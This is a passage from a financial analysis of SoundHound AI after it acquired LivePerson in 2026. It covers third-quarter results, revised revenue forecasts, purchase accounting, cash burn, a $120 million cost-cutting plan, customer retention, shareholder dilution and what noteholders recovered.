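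First-lien noteholders also received less than their rank would suggest. If second-lien notes made up $115 million of the roughly $350 million in secured debt, the first-lien noteholders received about 77 cents per dollar of principal and the second-lien noteholders about 75 cents. If the same total had been paid strictly in order of rank, the first-lien noteholders would have recovered all their principal and the second-lien noteholders about 28 cents per dollar. Lynrock may have accepted the more even split because the sale needed the second-lien noteholders' consent and some of them could also vote as shareholders.

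## The combined company since closing, September to December 2026

SoundHound published its first results as LivePerson's owner on November 5. They covered July to September, and SoundHound owned LivePerson for only the last 27 days of that period. According to FinancialContent's *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ:SOUN) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops* (2026), revenue was $62.4 million, 48.5% more than a year earlier but 5.1% less than analysts had expected. It was only about $0.5 million more than in the second quarter, before SoundHound owned LivePerson.

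The table compares second- and third-quarter results in millions of dollars. The second-quarter figures come from SoundHound AI's (2026) August results announcement. Most of the third-quarter figures come from *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Bets $120M In Cost Cuts* (Prior, 2026), an article in the Foreign Policy Journal.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 42.0 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
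| Gross margin | 42.6% | 45.1% | 34.1% |
| Operating loss | 116 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −14.5 | −9.6 | −20.7 |
| Cash at quarter end | 269 | 203 | 207.6 |

### Revenue without LivePerson

Prior and FinancialContent report revenue only for the whole company, so LivePerson's share has to be estimated. LivePerson's managers had expected revenue of $149.5 million from April to December, or about $15 million for 27 days. Customers were leaving, so the true figure may be nearer $12 million. That leaves $47 million to $50 million for the rest of SoundHound, up 13% to 20% from a year earlier but down about a fifth from the second quarter. Part of the yearly growth came from Interactions, which SoundHound had owned for only four weeks of the 2025 quarter.

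Most of the drop since the second quarter came from a decline in licences that SoundHound records as revenue all at once. According to Prior, these upfront licences fell from over 33% of revenue to roughly 10%, or from more than $20 million to about $6 million. All other revenue rose by about $15 million, roughly what LivePerson probably added, so SoundHound's own subscriptions and royalties seem to have grown very little.

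Moving from licences to subscriptions lowers revenue at first, even if customers pay the same total. On a three-year deal worth $3 million, SoundHound might record most of the money at once if it sold a licence, but only $250,000 a quarter if it sold a subscription. In *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Narrows Operating Losses Sharply*, Prior (2026) gave the move to subscriptions more weight than the missed sales forecast. Subscriptions would make SoundHound's uneven revenue steadier. But licence revenue also falls when a company signs fewer large deals, and one quarter's results aren't enough to separate the two causes.

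Billings, the amount SoundHound invoiced, were $44.7 million, up only 9.8% from a year earlier, according to FinancialContent. It says the gap between billings and revenue may signal slower growth ahead. But subscriptions would also spread out the invoices, so slow billings are consistent with both explanations.

### A lower forecast for SoundHound's own business

In August, SoundHound forecast 2026 revenue of $230 million to $260 million, excluding LivePerson. By December, its forecast was $250 million to $260 million, according to Prior. The newer forecast presumably includes LivePerson, because SoundHound had said it would update the forecast when the purchase closed.

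If the new forecast includes LivePerson's revenue, SoundHound has cut the forecast for its older business, even though the bottom of the overall range went up. LivePerson would contribute about $65 million between September 4 and the end of the year, based on its managers' forecast. That leaves $185 million to $195 million for everything else, about $55 million less than the middle of the August range. Even if LivePerson's revenue had already fallen to $100 million a year, it would add about $33 million, and the rest would still be below SoundHound's earlier minimum of $230 million.

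SoundHound still forecasts revenue of $350 million to $400 million for 2027. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $168.5 million, so its full-year forecast implies $81.5 million to $91.5 million in the last quarter. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $326 million to $366 million. SoundHound could therefore reach the bottom of its 2027 range with little or no growth, as long as LivePerson's customers stay.

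### How a falling share price reduced the reported loss

SoundHound's operating loss was about $46.5 million, or 74.5% of revenue, down from 276% a year earlier. Much of the improvement had little to do with how the business performed, though Prior called it dramatic in a November article.

As in 2025, SoundHound recorded a gain because it lowered its estimate of the amount it still owes the sellers of earlier acquisitions, which depends partly on its share price. The gain was $3.7 million in the second quarter and $23.4 million in the third. Without it, the operating loss would have grown from $47 million to about $70 million.

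Adjusted EBITDA excludes these gains, along with share-based pay and acquisition costs. The adjusted EBITDA loss more than doubled in one quarter, from $9.6 million to $20.7 million. In August SoundHound had credited "cost discipline" for the smaller second-quarter loss, but the licences probably mattered at least as much, because they cost very little to supply.

The loss of licence revenue also explains much of the fall in gross margin. SoundHound's licence revenue fell by about $14 million between the two quarters, while LivePerson's revenue probably added $8 million to $10 million of gross profit, judging by its managers' estimate of what the service costs to run. Overall, gross profit fell by $6.6 million, and some of that fall may come from the accounting for the acquisition.

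### The purchase price in the accounts

SoundHound has to divide the price it paid for LivePerson among the things it acquired. It first adds up LivePerson's cash and the invoices its customers hadn't paid, then subtracts what LivePerson owed. Next it estimates the value of LivePerson's software and customer relationships. It records the rest of the price as goodwill, which covers what a buyer pays for but cannot identify separately, such as the hope of selling voice software to banks that use LivePerson.

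Prior and FinancialContent do not give the split, and SoundHound's first version is likely to change, since American accounting rules allow a buyer up to a year to finish it. The split will affect results for years because SoundHound must charge the value of the software and the customer relationships against profit over their expected lives. The expected life of the customer relationships may be short, since customers have been leaving quickly. Similar charges already reduced SoundHound's gross profit by $5.7 million in the second quarter.

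SoundHound does not amortize goodwill, but it has to write it down if the business is worth less than its value in the accounts. The fall in SoundHound's share price since September makes a write-down more likely. A write-down would use no cash, but it would amount to an admission that SoundHound had overpaid for at least one of its acquisitions.

### Cash and debt

SoundHound's cash rose by almost $5 million in the third quarter, but only because it acquired LivePerson's cash, which the merger agreement required to be about $74 million at closing. SoundHound's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $44.0 million that quarter, compared with minus $34.1 million in the second quarter. A year earlier, SoundHound AI (2025) had reported $269 million in cash.

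If SoundHound kept spending at the third-quarter rate, its $207.6 million would last a little under five quarters. In August, management expected its cash to cover at least the next twelve months, according to Quartr's *SoundHound AI (SOUN) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. That is still plausible, but the company has little room to delay cutting costs. Raising money by selling more stock has also become expensive.

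SoundHound had no debt of its own in June, and it retired LivePerson's debt at closing. This went slightly further than SoundHound's April expectation of having no net debt, meaning no more debt than cash, as reported in *SoundHound to Acquire LivePerson for $43M, Targets $350M–$400M 2027 Revenue*, a summary of the announcement. With more than $200 million in cash, SoundHound would have met that expectation even if the last $20 million or so of LivePerson's convertible notes were still outstanding.

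### The $120 million savings plan

SoundHound plans to cut its annual costs by $120 million, with more than $80 million of those savings in place before January 2027. Prior reports that management expects the savings to be enough to reach its adjusted EBITDA target for the second half of 2027, even if revenue is at the bottom of the forecast range.

The $120 million savings target is roughly a quarter of what the two companies were spending. SoundHound's adjusted costs were about $286 million a year at the second-quarter rate, and LivePerson's managers had planned to spend $181 million in 2027, for a total of $467 million. Saving the full $120 million would reduce that to $347 million, just below the $350 million minimum for revenue. At that revenue, saving only $80 million would leave a loss of about $37 million. The calculation is rough, because some costs would fall with revenue and others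 may rise, but it supports management's timing and suggests little margin for error if revenue is near the minimum.

Savings on that scale almost certainly mean job cuts. *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Has $120 Million In Cost Cuts* (Scott, 2026) calls the plan a restructuring programme. SoundHound wants investors to watch adjusted EBITDA, which excludes acquisition-related severance pay, so the programme's cost will be hard to see in that measure even though the payments will use up cash.

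Some savings may come from SoundHound's own products. *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Cuts $15 Million In Costs* (Prior, 2026) reports that the company identified $15 million in savings by using its AI agents internally. SoundHound has also moved hundreds of customers to its own language models, which cut model costs more than tenfold. This move could help gross margin, though the third-quarter figures show no improvement yet.

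John Collins, formerly LivePerson's finance and operating chief, is now responsible for delivering the plan as SoundHound's finance chief. He replaced James Hom, who held the post on an interim basis. Collins should be well placed to find duplicated spending, but he spent his last years at LivePerson trying to cut costs faster than revenue fell, and having to do that again would be a poor outcome for SoundHound.

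### Keeping LivePerson's customers and selling them voice

LivePerson's 90 largest business customers bring in more than $100 million of recurring revenue a year, according to Prior. They average over $1.1 million each, well above the $680,000 average for its larger clients in 2025. SoundHound could therefore meet its April forecast of at least $100 million from LivePerson in 2027 by keeping these accounts alone. The target looks cautious, but it depends on a small number of companies. If ten average accounts left, SoundHound would have to replace about $11 million of annual revenue.

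Prior names LivePerson's past customer losses and the difficulty of joining the two companies' technology as the main risks to the savings plan. SoundHound could save money by closing older LivePerson systems, but might lose the clients that depend on them.

In May, Mohajer said SoundHound expected to offer voice software to LivePerson's customers immediately after closing, according to Barchart's *SoundHound AI Q1 earnings call highlights*. FinancialContent estimates that SoundHound needs 69 months to earn back what it spends on winning a new customer. LivePerson's existing customers should cost less to persuade, though a bank may still take many months to test and approve a voice agent.

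SoundHound has also won deals that did not need LivePerson, so they are not evidence that the purchase was a good decision. In the second quarter it signed a seven-figure contract with an American hospital group and a partnership in Latin America initially worth at least $10 million. It has since agreed with LG to put voice shopping on about 20 million televisions in the United States.

The table compares what SoundHound promised in April and May with its position in early December.

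| Promise | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| No net debt | Kept |
| Cost savings | $120 million a year planned, most of it due by January, but losses have not fallen |
| Voice sales to LivePerson's customers | No sales reported by Prior or FinancialContent |
| At least $100 million from LivePerson in 2027 | Within reach if the 90 largest customers stay |
| Profit sooner | Adjusted EBITDA worse than before the purchase, with a profit now due in the second half of 2027 |

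Over the 60 days to early December, analysts' average forecast for 2027 improved from a loss of 14 cents a share to a loss of 10 cents. A net loss that year would be compatible with management's target for adjusted EBITDA.

### Dilution and the fall in the shares

Existing shareholders gave up about 9% of the combined company in the purchase of LivePerson, and other new shares also diluted their holdings in 2026. Prior reports that the number of Class A shares, the kind that trades on Nasdaq, rose by about 17% between December 2025 and September 2026. The roughly 42 million shares that SoundHound issued for LivePerson account for about three-fifths of that increase. Much of the rest probably went to staff, to the sellers of earlier acquisitions and to investors who bought new stock. A 1% holding of Class A shares in December 2025 would have shrunk to about 0.85% by September 2026.

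That dilution explains only a small part of the fall in the share price. If the company's total value had stayed the same, 17% more shares would have lowered the price by about 15%, but by early December the price had fallen 67.2% since the start of the year. Investors' doubts about the industry are not enough to explain the fall either, since NICE's shares fell 23.3% over the same period and Five9's rose 29.2%.

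The sellers received SoundHound stock, so their result depends on when they sold it. The table gives the stock's value. The October price comes from *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Slides 46% In 2026* (Scott, 2026), and the November price is from just after the results.

| | SoundHound share price | Stock received per LivePerson share | Stock received by secured noteholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing terms | $7.08 | $3.31 | $261 million |
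| October 9 | $5.39 | $2.52 | $199 million |
| November 5 | $4.01 | $1.87 | $148 million |
| Early December | about $3.27 | $1.53 | $121 million |

Holders of Tel Aviv shares happened to do best. By December, their $3.31 in cash was more than twice what other shareholders had if they kept their stock. Noteholders who kept their stock had about 36 cents for each dollar LivePerson had owed them, including the cash they received at closing. A cash sale at $150 million, the bottom of the range other companies had mentioned, might have left noteholders with more, but no buyer made such an offer.

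LivePerson's ordinary shareholders received stock covered by a prospectus and could generally sell it at once. Lenders who accept stock in a debt settlement often receive it privately. They then can't sell it on the open market until the company registers the shares for resale or, usually, six months pass, which would be early March 2027. Registration lets them sell sooner, but other investors will also learn from it that a large block of stock may be sold.

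SoundHound's share price fell 24% between the closing terms and October 9, before the company had reported any results as LivePerson's owner. The noteholders could have been selling, but other investors may also have sold because they expected the noteholders to. Lynrock's filings would be better evidence. If Lynrock still held all the first-lien notes at closing, it received about 5% of SoundHound, a large enough stake that it would probably have to disclose it publicly.
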